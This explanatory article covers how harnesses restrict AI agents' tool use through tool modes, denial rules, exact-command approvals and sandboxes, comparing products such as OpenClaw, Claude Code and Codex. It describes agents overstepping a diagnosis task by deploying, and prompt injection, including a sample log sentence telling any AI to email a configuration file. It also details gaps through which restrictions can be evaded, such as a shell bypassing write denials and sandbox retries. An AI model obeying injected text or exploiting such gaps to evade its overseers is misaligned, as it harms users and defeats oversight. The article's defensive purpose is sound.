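# Controlling AI Agents' Tool Use with Tool Modes, Deterministic Denial and Effect-Bound Approvals

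## How an AI agent uses tools, and where controls can act

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Each action uses a tool, such as one that reads a file, writes a file, sends an email or runs a command in a shell, a text interface for operating a computer. The software around the model, called the *harness*, is ordinary code that offers the model its tools, checks the model's requests and executes them. An agent can change things in the world through the harness, for instance by deleting a customer's record or publishing a website. Any such change is an *effect*.

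Nearly every effect an agent has passes through the harness, so a designer can limit the agent there without relying on the model to cooperate. The harness can withhold tools from a session, refuse certain calls by fixed rules, or hold a call until a person approves that exact request. The mechanics of a tool call determine where each limit applies.

### The tool-call loop

Suppose a developer maintains an online shop whose code is in a repository, a folder under version control, at `/work/shop`. The developer starts an agent there with read, write, email and shell tools, and asks it why the staging deployment fails. Staging is the private copy of the site where the team tests changes before customers see them.

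The harness first assembles a request to the model, containing the developer's question and a list of the tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows such a list from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: a shell tool that takes a command, a working directory and a time limit; a tool for updating a plan; a web search; and a weather forecast that an outside program supplies. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model receives only this description of a tool and, later, the result, never the tool's code.

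The model then either answers the developer or emits a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call contains an identifier, the tool's name and an input. The agent in `/work/shop` might begin with a call that names the read tool and the path of the deployment log. The call is only text, and nothing happens to any file unless the harness executes it.

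The next step is to check the call, which a careless harness skips. Anthropic's kit for building agents checks it in several steps. Scripts attached by the developer can refuse the call, then the permission rules apply, and a call that is still undecided can go to a function in the application, which may ask a person to decide. If the call passes, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. The loop repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call. A single turn can contain hundreds of calls, as Bolin notes, so reviewing every one would take a person a long time.

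The shop's agent has read the log and the deployment script, found a wrong setting and corrected it with the write tool. It now proposes a shell call that would run `./deploy.sh staging` in `/work/shop` to publish the current code to the staging site.

The harness can act at three points before this command runs. It can leave the shell out of the tool list at the start, check the proposed command against its rules, or hold the command and ask the developer. Once the command is running, the remaining control is a *sandbox*, an enforced boundary on the files, network and processes that the code can reach.

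Applications have less control over some tools. Some run on the model provider's computers, and for web search or code execution Anthropic's servers have usually finished the work before the application receives anything. The application then can't check the call and can only decide whether to enable the tool. (If the model requests such a tool together with one that the application runs, the application gets control back first.) Other tools come from outside programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool but leaves MCP tools to enforce their own limits. An MCP program can also change the tools it offers during a session, so the list a developer reviewed may be out of date.

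### Where bad calls come from

A harmful call can start as a simple mistake. The model might misread the log, pick the wrong tool or get an argument wrong. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for an entry of 23.50 but the payload contains 2350. In the shop, the model might enter `production` when the developer wanted `staging`.

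A model can overreach even when its tool call is competent. The developer asked only why the deployment fails. If the agent finds the cause, fixes it and proposes to deploy, it has moved from answering a question to changing a running system. Many developers would welcome that, but others would object, for example because a colleague is using staging for a test that afternoon. The text of the command doesn't show whether this developer would object. Zhu and Wang also describe a slower form of overreach, in which a long exchange gradually shifts the model's plan away from the original request.

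*Prompt injection* is text by an outside author that appears in material the agent reads and steers it towards actions the user did not request. Suppose the deployment log includes a sentence from a stranger telling any AI that reads it to email the shop's configuration file to some address. The stranger has no account on the developer's machine and has never messaged the agent. OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people reach through chat channels, can encounter such text even if only its owner can message it. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* lists web pages, emails, documents, attachments and pasted logs among the carriers.

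Whether the model makes a mistake, oversteps its task or follows an outsider's instructions, the harness receives the same kind of request, a tool name with some arguments. A control at that point can therefore act without determining why the model proposed the call. For example, a rule against deploying to production works equally well in all three cases.

Prompt injection also makes the agent what computer scientists call a *confused deputy*, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The agent has the developer's authority to read files and send mail, but the stranger steering it has none of that authority. Hardy's example, which he describes as nearly true, took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could keep statistics on its own use. Users could also tell the compiler where to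 put debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

On Hardy's diagnosis, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler permission over its home directory. The compiler then ran with both its own permission and that of the user who had started it, and it could not specify which one to use for which file. The same problem can arise with agents. A tool that reads files in `/work/shop` does little harm by itself, but if the agent also has an email tool, any file it reads can influence what leaves the company. Zhu and Wang describe a business example in which an organisation gives an agent a credential for both reading and exporting records, because some of its workflows need both. A user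 asks for a summary of an attachment, and the attachment contains an instruction to export everything. A check on the credential alone would allow the export, because the credential covers exporting.

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user who wanted output in a certain place had to hand over their own authority to write there. An approval for one exact command is loosely similar, since it authorizes the agent to run only that command.

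### Instructions in the prompt and checks in code

The simplest precaution is to tell the model not to deploy without asking. Developers put this instruction in the prompt or in a file of standing instructions, and it helps because it changes what the model tries to do. But the model receives it as text, alongside the log and the developer's question, and may not follow it. In a long session, its exact wording may also be lost. Codex, for example, replaces a conversation that exceeds a set length with a shorter representation.

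A check in code runs after the model has produced a tool call, so it applies even if the model disregards the rule. According to Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, its coding agent, the program enforces the permission rules, while prompts and instruction files only shape what the model attempts. Codex combines the two by describing its sandbox in the prompt, along with instructions on when to ask for permission. This prevents some futile attempts, and the sandbox still applies if the model ignores the description.

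Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that better training cannot make the instruction as reliable as the check. A model receives trusted instructions and untrusted documents as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). The labels that mark who is speaking are also tokens, and an attacker can write them. However well it is trained, the model has to tell commands from data by their content, part of which the attacker controls. They state as a theorem that some input will therefore have a non-zero probability of passing for a trusted instruction.

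This result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof is only a sketch and "non-zero" could mean one chance in two or one in a billion. The actual rate has to be measured in tests. OpenClaw's developers cite a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may well do better. Still, 0.5% is one attempt in 200, attempts take little effort, and the same developers cite success rates above 80% for attackers who adapt to the defence they face. These figures seem to support the developers' advice that owners treat the choice of a resistant model as the first layer of defence and rely on enforcement in code to prevent any damage they could not accept.

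Bhattarai and Vu's design has three phases. The model proposes an action from a finite vocabulary, a checker that contains no language model decides whether to allow it, and a trusted adapter turns an allowed action into the actual tool call. They conclude that if the checker is correct and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause an action that the checker denies. This is nearly true by definition, and the difficulty is meeting the two conditions. Bhattarai and Vu also stress that the guarantee is narrow. It covers only authorization, so an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

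### The reference monitor

Those conditions are much older than language models. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer while some of them wrote their own programs on it. Operating systems of the time had more than 100,000 instructions and mostly ran with memory protection turned off for their own code, so an error almost anywhere in them could give a hostile user control of the whole machine. Anderson's solution was the *reference monitor*. Whenever a running program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do, including whether the user may only read or also write.

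Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this. The system must always invoke it, for every program, including the operating system. It must be tamper-proof. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test, "exhaustively if necessary", because otherwise they have no grounds for believing it is correct.

Bhattarai and Vu give their checker the monitor's role and treat the language model as the untrusted program. Current harnesses meet some of the monitor's requirements better than others. The application's own checks don't run on every call, because some tools run on a provider's servers. Preventing tampering takes some care when the agent can write files. Claude Code, for example, saves some of a developer's *standing permissions*, rules that let future matching calls run without a new approval, in a folder inside the repository where the agent works. It normally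 asks before writing to that folder, but not in a mode that skips permission prompts. Keeping the checker small may be the hardest of the three requirements. One line of shell can contain several commands, so a checker has to understand a fair amount of the shell's grammar before it can apply a rule. Hardy had already seen checks grow this way at Tymshare, where the conditions for opening a file had reached fourteen logical operators, and each new clause either opened a security hole or broke a legitimate program.

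### The three controls

A *tool mode* is a session setting that determines which tools the agent has. If the developer had started the shop's agent in a mode with only the read tool, the agent could still have explained the failure, but it would have had no shell to deploy from.

In *deterministic denial*, a fixed rule in code refuses a tool call, and the answer is always the same for the same call, state and *policy*. A policy is the set of rules that maps each proposed call to allow, ask or deny. For example, an agent can keep access to the shell while a rule refuses any command that deploys to production, whatever reasons the model gives.

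An *effect-bound approval* permits only the exact action shown to the person who approved it. Approval of `./deploy.sh staging` doesn't cover a production deployment or a version of the script edited after the approval. No harness can identify an action's effect in advance, so real systems bind the approval to the inputs that should determine the effect, such as the command, its working directory, its environment and the files it uses.

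These names are descriptive, as the field has no standard ones. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes all three controls: permission modes affect which tools exist, a denial always overrides other settings, and an approved command runs only if nothing in its binding has changed. OpenClaw's developers say the agents Claude Code, Codex and Goose also have code-enforced approvals.

A control has no effect unless it is switched on. OpenClaw's documentation describes approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent, unsuited to separating hostile users from each other. By default, for a trusted single operator, commands on the host machine run without approval prompts. A developer who kept that default would find out about `./deploy.sh staging` only after it had run.

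## Tool modes that remove tools from a session

A tool mode is *structural* when it limits the agent by leaving tools out, as a mode with only the read tool would have done in the shop. The harness doesn't describe the missing tools to the model, and won't run one if the model calls it anyway. Zhu and Wang's gateway hides the export tool when the request is for a summary, and returns an error if the tool is called anyway. The server does this filtering because Zhu and Wang don't trust the client program to do it.

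### Three designs called "read-only"

Products use the phrase "read-only" for at least three arrangements, which fail in different ways.

A structural mode removes write tools from the session. The model plans with the tools that remain, so it wastes no turns on calls that would fail, and nobody has to predict what arguments it might try.

A harness can also keep the writing tools on the list and refuse calls to them. Claude Code supports both designs. According to Anthropic, a deny rule that gives only a tool's name removes the tool from the model's context, while a rule with a pattern, such as one for commands that begin with `rm`, leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls. When OpenClaw sends a side request through Codex, it keeps the parent conversation's exact tool descriptions but denies use of the tools, apparently so that the provider can reuse its cached processing of the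 shared text. Keeping tools on the list is as safe as removing them only if the harness refuses every call to them.

In the third arrangement, the tool runs in an environment where it can't write. Codex supports this through its sandbox setting. According to course slides from UT Austin, that setting determines what the agent can touch, while the approval policy determines when it must ask. With a read-only sandbox, the agent can still use its shell to search files, but any command that tries to change a file fails.

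Labelling a tool is a weaker control than any of these. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools, each declared as read, write or commit, where "commit" means an irreversible or wide-ranging effect. Every member of an organisation can see all the tools published there, and the system checks permissions only at execution. The "read" label is the developer's claim that a tool has no side effects, and it doesn't prevent them if the claim is wrong. OpenAI's Codex always asks for approval when an outside tool's own labels mark it as destructive, even if they also mark it as read-only.

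### OpenClaw's four modes

OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* sets out four modes. Each combines a limit on files with a choice of who reviews shell commands.

| Mode | File access | Who reviews shell commands | Who may select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| read-only | Reads inside the session's folder; no editing tools | Nobody, as OpenClaw refuses them all | Anyone with write permission as an operator |
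| guarded | Reads and writes inside the folder | A person, except for commands on an allowlist | Anyone with write permission as an operator |
| workspace | Reads and writes inside the folder | A reviewer model, which can allow, deny or ask a person | Anyone with write permission as an operator |
| full | Unrestricted | Nobody | Administrators only |

If the shop's agent proposed `./deploy.sh staging`, OpenClaw would refuse it in read-only mode and run it immediately in full mode. In guarded mode, OpenClaw would ask the developer to approve the command unless it was already on the allowlist. In workspace mode, a *reviewer model* would judge the call in place of a person. If the reviewer refuses a call, OpenClaw gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. OpenClaw doesn't notify a person of each refusal, but it does ask one to decide if the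 reviewer fails to answer or refuses three times in a row.

The read-only mode omits the editing tools but refuses shell commands when the agent tries to run them. Both methods give the developer the same outcome. An auditor can check the tool list to see whether the editing tools are gone, but blocking shell commands depends on a refusal that has to cover every way of starting one.

The folder boundary also needs its own code, because a symbolic link (a file-system entry that points to another path) can sit inside `/work/shop` and lead outside it. OpenClaw's file tools therefore refuse links that lead outside the folder.

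Other settings mostly make a mode stricter. An override attached to a single message can only tighten the session's mode, and tool denials and sandbox limits apply in every mode, including full. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* said that other settings could only make a mode stricter, including the host's approval file, where the owner can set minimum requirements for shell commands. In the current version, full mode overrides those minimums if an administrator explicitly selects it. The minimums apply again if someone tightens the session's security setting, but not if they tighten only the setting for when to ask for approval. An owner who wrote the approval file to cover every session should therefore check who holds administrator rights.

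If nobody specifies a mode, a new session uses the general configuration, which by default lets a trusted owner's agent run host commands without prompts. The owner can set a default mode for new sessions, and if that default is full, OpenClaw lowers it to workspace for a creator who isn't an administrator. The default mode applies only to sessions that an identified operator creates directly, so the owner has to restrict autonomous runs, which nobody may be watching, through the general configuration.

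Users can usually change the mode during a task. OpenClaw then cancels any pending approvals, but it can't undo what has already happened. If a developer switches to read-only after `./deploy.sh staging` has started, anything the script has already published stays published. Some kinds of run don't support live changes, so OpenClaw rejects the change and the developer has to stop the task before switching modes.

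### Hidden tools in GitLab and Claude Code

GitLab, a platform for hosting and deploying code, has a beta feature called *Agent tool governance* that lets administrators set each tool to Always Allow, Always Ask or Always Deny. The agent can't see a tool set to Always Deny, and the user never sees a prompt for it. If the agent's plan requires the tool anyway, the agent receives an error that the tool is unavailable because of policy.

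Administrators set the rules according to the user's role, so a developer can't escape a restriction by picking another mode from a menu. The rule for a project can't be looser than the rule for the group of projects it belongs to. The system *fails closed*, meaning it refuses when it can't complete a check, so the agent gets no tools if the service that resolves the rules has a persistent error.

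According to GitLab's documentation, tools are grouped by whether they read, write or delete. By default, GitLab allows read tools and asks before running the others, but a tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow. These two defaults are hard to reconcile for a write tool that nobody has configured, so an administrator who cares about such a tool should set its rule explicitly.

Claude Code's modes mostly determine when the user sees a prompt. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six:

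| Mode | What runs without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads | Sensitive work |
| acceptEdits | Reads, file edits and common file commands | Code that the user is reviewing |
| plan | Reads, plus commands a reviewer model approves, where available | Exploring code before changing it |
| auto | Everything, with checks by a reviewer model | Long tasks |
| dontAsk | Only what the user has approved in advance | Automated scripts |
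| bypassPermissions | Everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

Most of these modes keep the writing tools in the session and differ in whether a person, a model or nobody must approve a call. The dontAsk mode refuses any call that would otherwise have caused a prompt, which makes it the mode most like a shorter tool list, though it doesn't remove the tools. To remove a tool, the user writes a deny rule with the tool's bare name, and that rule applies in all six modes. Since version 2.1.283, Anthropic has made auto the default mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, so a user who changes nothing gets the whole tool list and a reviewer model.

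Plan mode allows more than the read-only access most people would expect. The agent explores the code and writes a plan, and Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves it. Shell commands still run during planning, after a model or the user reviews them. If someone starts a terminal session in a way that makes bypassPermissions available, Claude Code doesn't enforce plan mode's blocks, even if the user later switches to plan mode for safety. The model is still instructed not to edit, but any edit it attempts goes through without a prompt. Claude Code does enforce the blocks in runs without an interactive terminal.

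### Narrowing the list to the current request

A session can contain many requests, and a single mode has to allow every tool they need. Zhu and Wang's *intent-governed authorization* chooses the tools separately for each request. To do this, the gateway reads only the user's own message, not attachments, web pages or tool output. It then issues a certificate that lists the kinds of action the user asked for, the records involved, limits on the effect and a short expiry time. The gateway keeps only the tools that the organisation's standing policy allows and the certificate justifies.

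When a user asks "show me this period's records and summarize any anomalies", the session keeps the tool for reading records but not the one for exporting them. A request to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks needs two certificates, one for the search and one for the deletion, which the gateway issues only after the user has chosen a record.

The gateway only removes tools, so a bad certificate can't reveal one that the standing policy withholds. This holds whether or not the request is understood correctly. Confining the agent to what the user asked is harder, because a certificate can be too broad and still lie within the policy. A program has to turn the user's ordinary language into exact limits, and in Zhu and Wang's main tests that program was a language model.

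Three open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B), tested on 55 requests each, identified the kind of action correctly 73% to 85% of the time but extracted the right limits on resources only 18% to 58% of the time. Identifying that the user wants to create something is apparently much easier than specifying which record and how much.

A further test measured how a shorter tool list affects models' behaviour. It ran each model on 54 attack tasks, once with the full list and once with the shorter one.

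| Model | Unsafe proposals, full list | Unsafe proposals, narrowed list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 70% |

Narrowing the list reduced unsafe proposals from every model, but many remained. These used tools that were still on the list to read something the user hadn't asked for or to submit an overbroad payload. When the gateway also checked each call's arguments against limits, it accepted none of them. The result was similar in a small scripted check with seven attack or ambiguous tasks, where narrowing the list alone let two unsafe actions execute and checking the arguments alone let none execute.

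The largest test ran model-written certificates and calls through the whole gateway. Three models each attempted 34 tasks three times, for a total of 306 trials, of which 198 were attack or ambiguous and 108 were benign. The gateway hid about 80% of the tools. It accepted 40 unsafe proposals, all as drafts for later review, and executed none of them. In 24 cases, the proposal inflated the amount in a record the user had asked to create. In the other 16, deceptive tool metadata steered the model towards a draft that a certificate for creating records would cover.

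The zero is less impressive given the results of the benign trials. None of the 108 benign tasks ran to completion without review, 36 produced a draft, and 67 failed because the model wrote a malformed call. A gateway that completed no tasks at all would also score zero on harmful ones. The certificates can only partly explain the result, since the gateway underneath already turned risky writes into drafts. In a separate run of 176 scripted cases without a language model, that gateway executed nothing unsafe even with the certificates switched off.

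In the scripted run, 44 of the 102 benign tasks ran straight to completion with the certificates off, and the same number did with certificates that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves. Correct narrowing therefore seems compatible with getting work done, and most of the trouble comes from models that write imprecise certificates and bad calls. Zhu and Wang also rescored the large test under stricter limits, which would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts but left only 15 of the 36 benign ones. They wrote those limits after seeing the failures, and they also wrote all the tasks, so none of these rates is a reliable forecast for a real deployment.

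### From an absent tool to an absent effect

The argument for structural modes is that an effect cannot occur if the tool it needs is absent. If this works, nobody has to judge the model's reasons or interpret a command, and even cleverly written injected text cannot get the model to use the missing tool.

The premise that an agent needs a tool to produce an effect is close to true when the harness carries out all of the agent's actions. An operator can check that a tool is absent, and OpenClaw logs an entry when a policy rule removes tools. But the conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that no remaining tool can produce the same effect.

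Let T be the set of tools in a session, and let E(t) be the set of effects that a tool t can produce across all possible arguments. A single call can produce any effect in the union of the sets E(t) over T. Removing a tool eliminates an effect only if no remaining tool can produce it. The shell can create, change and delete files, so E(shell) contains practically everything in E(write), and removing the write tool while keeping the shell leaves the union almost unchanged.

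OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* gives owners the same warning. Its tool policy checks tool names and doesn't inspect what a shell command does, so denying `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch` doesn't make an allowed shell read-only. Owners can easily miss this because OpenClaw puts the file tools in one group and the shell, with other ways of running code, in another. For a read-only agent, OpenClaw advises denying the second group too, unless a sandbox or some other boundary on the host enforces the restriction. Anthropic describes the same problem with network access. An owner can limit Claude Code's web-fetching tool to chosen sites, but if the shell is available, shell commands can still reach any address.

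The shell is the clearest counterexample, but OpenClaw also has tools that schedule jobs, operate a browser, control a computer and start new sessions. OpenClaw makes child runs inherit their parent's restrictions, since an agent could otherwise get around a restriction by starting a new session with a full set of tools.

A less obvious case is the tool that lets an agent request lasting changes to OpenClaw itself. An owner can authorize such changes in advance, and according to OpenClaw, this permission is independent of the agent's direct tools. The changes can include installing a plugin or configuring a service, either of which may lead to code running on the host, even if the owner has denied the session's shell and editing tools. An owner therefore can't assume that denying the shell closes every route to running code. Setting automatic approval to false requires a person to decide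 on each change. If the owner has never changed that setting, a restricted session already needs a person's approval.

A list of every effect a single call can have also leaves out what two calls can do together, such as reading the shop's configuration file and then emailing it, so an owner has to consider the tools in combination.

The structural argument is strongest when the list is short enough for someone to say what each tool can do. OpenClaw's background jobs that use Codex to write session titles are a limiting case. By default, they run in a private workspace with a read-only sandbox and no tools that the model can call. A hostile sentence in the conversation might produce a strange title, but the model has no tools it could be tricked into using.

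### What a sandbox adds and leaves open

When a task needs a shell, the limit has to apply to what a command can reach once it runs, and a sandbox can enforce that. OpenClaw can run tools in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the files. The owner chooses whether the agent's workspace is absent from the container, read-only, or readable and writable. If `/work/shop` is read-only there, a command that tries to change the deployment script fails, however the model writes it. This makes the hidden premise much easier to establish, because nobody has to list every program that could write a file.

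A sandbox restricts only the tools that run inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but according to Anthropic, the file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that the user attaches) still run directly on the host. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine restricts those too. OpenClaw can sandbox its file tools as well as the shell, but one common setting sandboxes every session except the main one. Owners who test a group chat and find it sandboxed may wrongly assume that their own session is too.

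Owners can also weaken the sandbox by mounting parts of the host in it. Any host folder they mount in an OpenClaw container is visible there, and is writable unless they specify otherwise. Mounting the control socket of Docker, the software that runs the containers, effectively gives the container control of the host. Even without such mounts, the sandbox is, in OpenClaw's words, "not a perfect security boundary".

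Limiting an agent's file access requires limiting its network access too. According to Anthropic, a compromised agent could send out private files such as SSH keys, which log a user in to other machines, if it had no network limit, and could tamper with the system to gain network access if it had no file limit. Codex keeps the network off by default in the sandbox setting that lets it write to the project.

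Many tasks still need some network access, if only to install a package. An allowlist of hosts limits where data can go but does not check what is sent, and Anthropic warns that any permitted connection can leak whatever the agent can read. If a permitted host accepts uploads from strangers, the list may do little to keep data confidential.

An agent in a read-only sandbox can still change outside systems if the sandbox contains credentials for them. Suppose the shop's container mounts `/work/shop` as read-only but holds the staging login and can reach the staging server. The agent can't edit the deployment script, but it can still run `./deploy.sh staging` and publish the site, because the deployment changes another machine. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep the login out of the container or the staging server off the network list.

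Finally, a harness may let commands run outside its own sandbox. By default, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule or bypassPermissions can approve the retry without a prompt. A strict setting turns the retry off. OpenClaw similarly lets authorized users run commands outside the sandbox, which it calls elevated execution. An owner can prevent this by making the sandbox a requirement of a user's role. OpenClaw then refuses to run commands for that user if it can't set up the sandbox.

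### Agents that bring their own tools

A harness can remove only the tools it controls. OpenClaw can hand a conversation to another agent program, such as Codex, which has its own loop and its own shell. OpenClaw's *Codex harness runtime* says that Codex then owns more of the loop, and that OpenClaw fits its tools around it. OpenClaw's table of modes therefore covers only the tools that OpenClaw manages, and the connected program may keep others under its own permissions. A session in a mode described as "editing tools omitted" may still have editing tools from the connected program.

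OpenClaw fixes this by making some denials restrict Codex's own tools too. It keeps an audited list of tools, including those for fetching web pages and generating images, whose denial needn't affect Codex's own tools. If an owner denies only tools on that list, OpenClaw applies the denial itself and leaves Codex's usual tools in place. If the owner denies anything else, including an unknown name or a wildcard, OpenClaw switches Codex to a restricted set. This is sensible for unknown names and wildcards, since OpenClaw can't tell what the owner meant to exclude.

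A default tool profile, which is a preset list of allowed tools, doesn't trigger the switch because OpenClaw doesn't count it as an explicit restriction. If an owner relies on such a profile to keep an agent read-only, Codex could still have its normal tools. The owner should inspect the connected program's tools and permissions separately, or choose a denial that forces the restricted set.

### When a mode is too narrow

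When a mode lacks a tool the agent needs, the work stops and the user looks for a more permissive mode, which may allow far more than the task requires. For example, if the only alternative to "no shell" is "any command", a developer who needs one test run ends up giving the agent unrestricted shell access.

Current products often make it easy to grant broad permissions. In OpenClaw's list of fixes for "sandbox jail", the first fix for a blocked tool is to turn off ordinary sandboxing, and the second is to allow just that tool inside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the prompt for a shell command can offer to approve the command and switch the session to auto mode in one keypress. When a plan is ready in a session started with bypass enabled, Anthropic describes one of the options for approving it as a switch to no further prompts for the session.

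These interface features don't show how many users choose broader access, but they do create an incentive to choose it. Designers can reduce that incentive by making narrow access just as easy to get. Zhu and Wang's second certificate, for example, lets the user delete one chosen record and nothing more. Organisations can also restrict the broadest setting. OpenClaw reserves full mode for administrators, and Claude Code's managed settings can disable bypassPermissions for everyone. Such restrictions probably work best when the narrower modes are good enough to use, since a frustrated developer might otherwise run a different agent that the organisation doesn't manage.

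### The deployment example as a read-only diagnosis

Suppose the developer starts again in OpenClaw's read-only mode, with `/work/shop` as the session's folder. The agent reads the deployment log and the script, finds the wrong setting, and replies with the file, the line and the value it recommends. It has no tool to make the correction, and OpenClaw blocks the shell call that would deploy, so the colleague using staging that afternoon isn't disturbed.

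The log also contains the stranger's sentence asking for the configuration file by email. The mode's description covers files and shell commands but not mail tools, so the developer should deny the mail tool by name. The session then has no way to send the file out, though the sentence can still distort the diagnosis, for example by leading the agent to blame the wrong setting.

If the log doesn't explain the failure, the agent may need to know which version staging is running. The developer could switch to a mode with a shell, but the agent could then do everything else a shell allows. The structural argument would still hold if the developer instead added a custom tool that takes no arguments and returns the version number, because someone can read the tool's code and state its effects. If the agent needs to search and compare many files, a sandboxed shell might be better, with the folder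 mounted as read-only, no network and no staging login.

Read-only mode prevented effects during the diagnosis, but it did not remove what the model had read. When OpenClaw runs the agent itself, it updates the tools without restarting the conversation. If the developer now widens the mode, the stranger's sentence will still be in the model's context when the write tool and the shell appear. The developer can instead check the diagnosis, open a new session in guarded mode and give it only the diagnosis. In the new session, the agent corrects the setting and proposes `./deploy.sh staging`, and OpenClaw holds the command until the developer answers. Claude Code has an optional setting for a similar purpose, which adds a choice to approve a plan and clear the planning context.

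## Rules that deny a tool call in code

In the guarded session, the agent has a shell again because it needs one to publish to staging, but the same shell can also publish to production. A tool mode can't allow one deployment and refuse the other, since both use the same tool and differ by one word in its argument. The harness therefore needs a rule that tests the argument.

### The decision function

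Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, write such a check as a function:

D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Agentao is a harness that developers can embed in their own applications. T is its set of tools, A the set of possible arguments, Σ the state the harness has recorded, and P the policy. PROMPT means the harness asks a person. If the shop's agent proposes a production deployment, the inputs are the shell tool, the command `./deploy.sh production` with its folder `/work/shop`, the harness's record of the session, and the developer's rules. The model's explanation of why it wants to deploy isn't an input.

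Each rule in Agentao has an outcome and three tests, which check the tool's name, the arguments, and the state. The rule matches a call only if all three tests succeed. The test on the state lets a rule depend on earlier events. For example, a rule could refuse every deployment until the harness has recorded a passing run of the shop's tests.

### Evaluating a call

The harness first *normalises* the call, converting the model's text into a standard form that the rules can test. It decodes the arguments, looks up the tool and resolves any file paths. For a shell command, Claude Code splits the line into its parts and strips certain wrappers, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. According to Anthropic, a line runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies, while a deny rule that matches any part blocks the whole line.

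The harness then finds the matching rules and applies an order of precedence if they disagree. Agentao first refuses any call that fails a built-in safety check, would write in read-only mode, or matches a denial set for the current run. It then applies the first match among the application's own rules or, if there is none, the first match among the rules of the session's mode.

If a call matches no rule, Agentao runs it unless the tool is flagged as requiring confirmation, in which case a person must approve it. This is more permissive than Jin and colleagues suggest when they describe their procedure as failing closed when authority is ambiguous. A well-formed call to a known tool can run because nobody wrote a rule for it or set the flag. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes a similar default for an agent that operates Azure cloud systems. OpenClaw's tool policy is stricter, since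 any non-empty allow list blocks every tool that isn't on it.

The check itself can also fail. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports tests of four gates, small functions that compare a proposed call with a written policy and the current database. A gate that crashes lets the call through, so that bugs in the gates don't block correct calls. This is sensible when the gates are mainly meant to help an agent complete tasks correctly, but it is a poor choice for a denial that has to hold, because any input that crashes the gate also lets the call through.

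If a harness can't parse a command, the safe response depends on the kind of rule. An OpenClaw allowlist entry that restricts arguments doesn't match a command whose arguments OpenClaw can't parse, so the entry doesn't allow that command. But a deny rule that failed to match for the same reason would let the command through. In Manual mode, Claude Code therefore asks the user about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. If OpenClaw needs an approval and can't reach anyone, it denies the command by default.

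After denying a call, the harness tells the agent what happened, and the wording can affect what the agent does next. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks, returns the name of the rule and the policy sentence behind it so the agent can replan. Agentao tells the model not to attempt the same action by other means. Suggesting other tools is less risky if the harness blocks calls by default, because any alternative then needs a rule that allows it. If the harness blocks only the calls on a list, the same suggestion could lead the agent to a call that the list should have included.

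### When two rules match

Suppose the developer writes two rules in this order, where the star stands for any text:

1. allow `./deploy.sh *`
2. deny `./deploy.sh production`

Both rules match a production deployment, so the outcome depends on the harness's precedence.

| Precedence | Rules in this order | Rules in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Deny always wins | Refuses production | Refuses production |
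| First match wins | Deploys to production | Refuses production |
| Last match wins | Refuses production | Deploys to production |

In OpenClaw's tool policy and Claude Code, a rule that denies a call overrides any rule that allows it. An auditor who finds a rule denying access to production therefore knows that it applies, whatever the order of the rules. Amp, another coding agent, applies the first matching rule in a permission system that it now labels as legacy. Kilo's *Agent Permissions* describes the opposite convention, in which the last matching rule applies and broad rules go first. Copying a policy unchanged between Amp and Kilo could therefore reverse its meaning.

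When deny rules override allow rules, nobody can write an exception to a denial. In Claude Code, a rule that denies `aws *`, meaning every command to Amazon's cloud, also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if another rule allows that command by name. The shop's developer therefore can't deny all deployments and then allow staging. They have to either deny production specifically, or allow staging and rely on the default to refuse the rest.

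Products also differ in whether they check "ask" or "allow" rules first. Claude Code checks ask rules first, so a developer who allows `./deploy.sh *` and adds an ask rule for production gets a prompt before deploying there. Microsoft's and Docker's agents check allow rules first, so with the same two rules they would deploy without asking. Microsoft intends this as a convenience that lets users skip approval for a tool they have already validated in one conversation. When Microsoft's agent is in Autonomous mode, it automatically approves calls that match an ask rule, so no person is asked.

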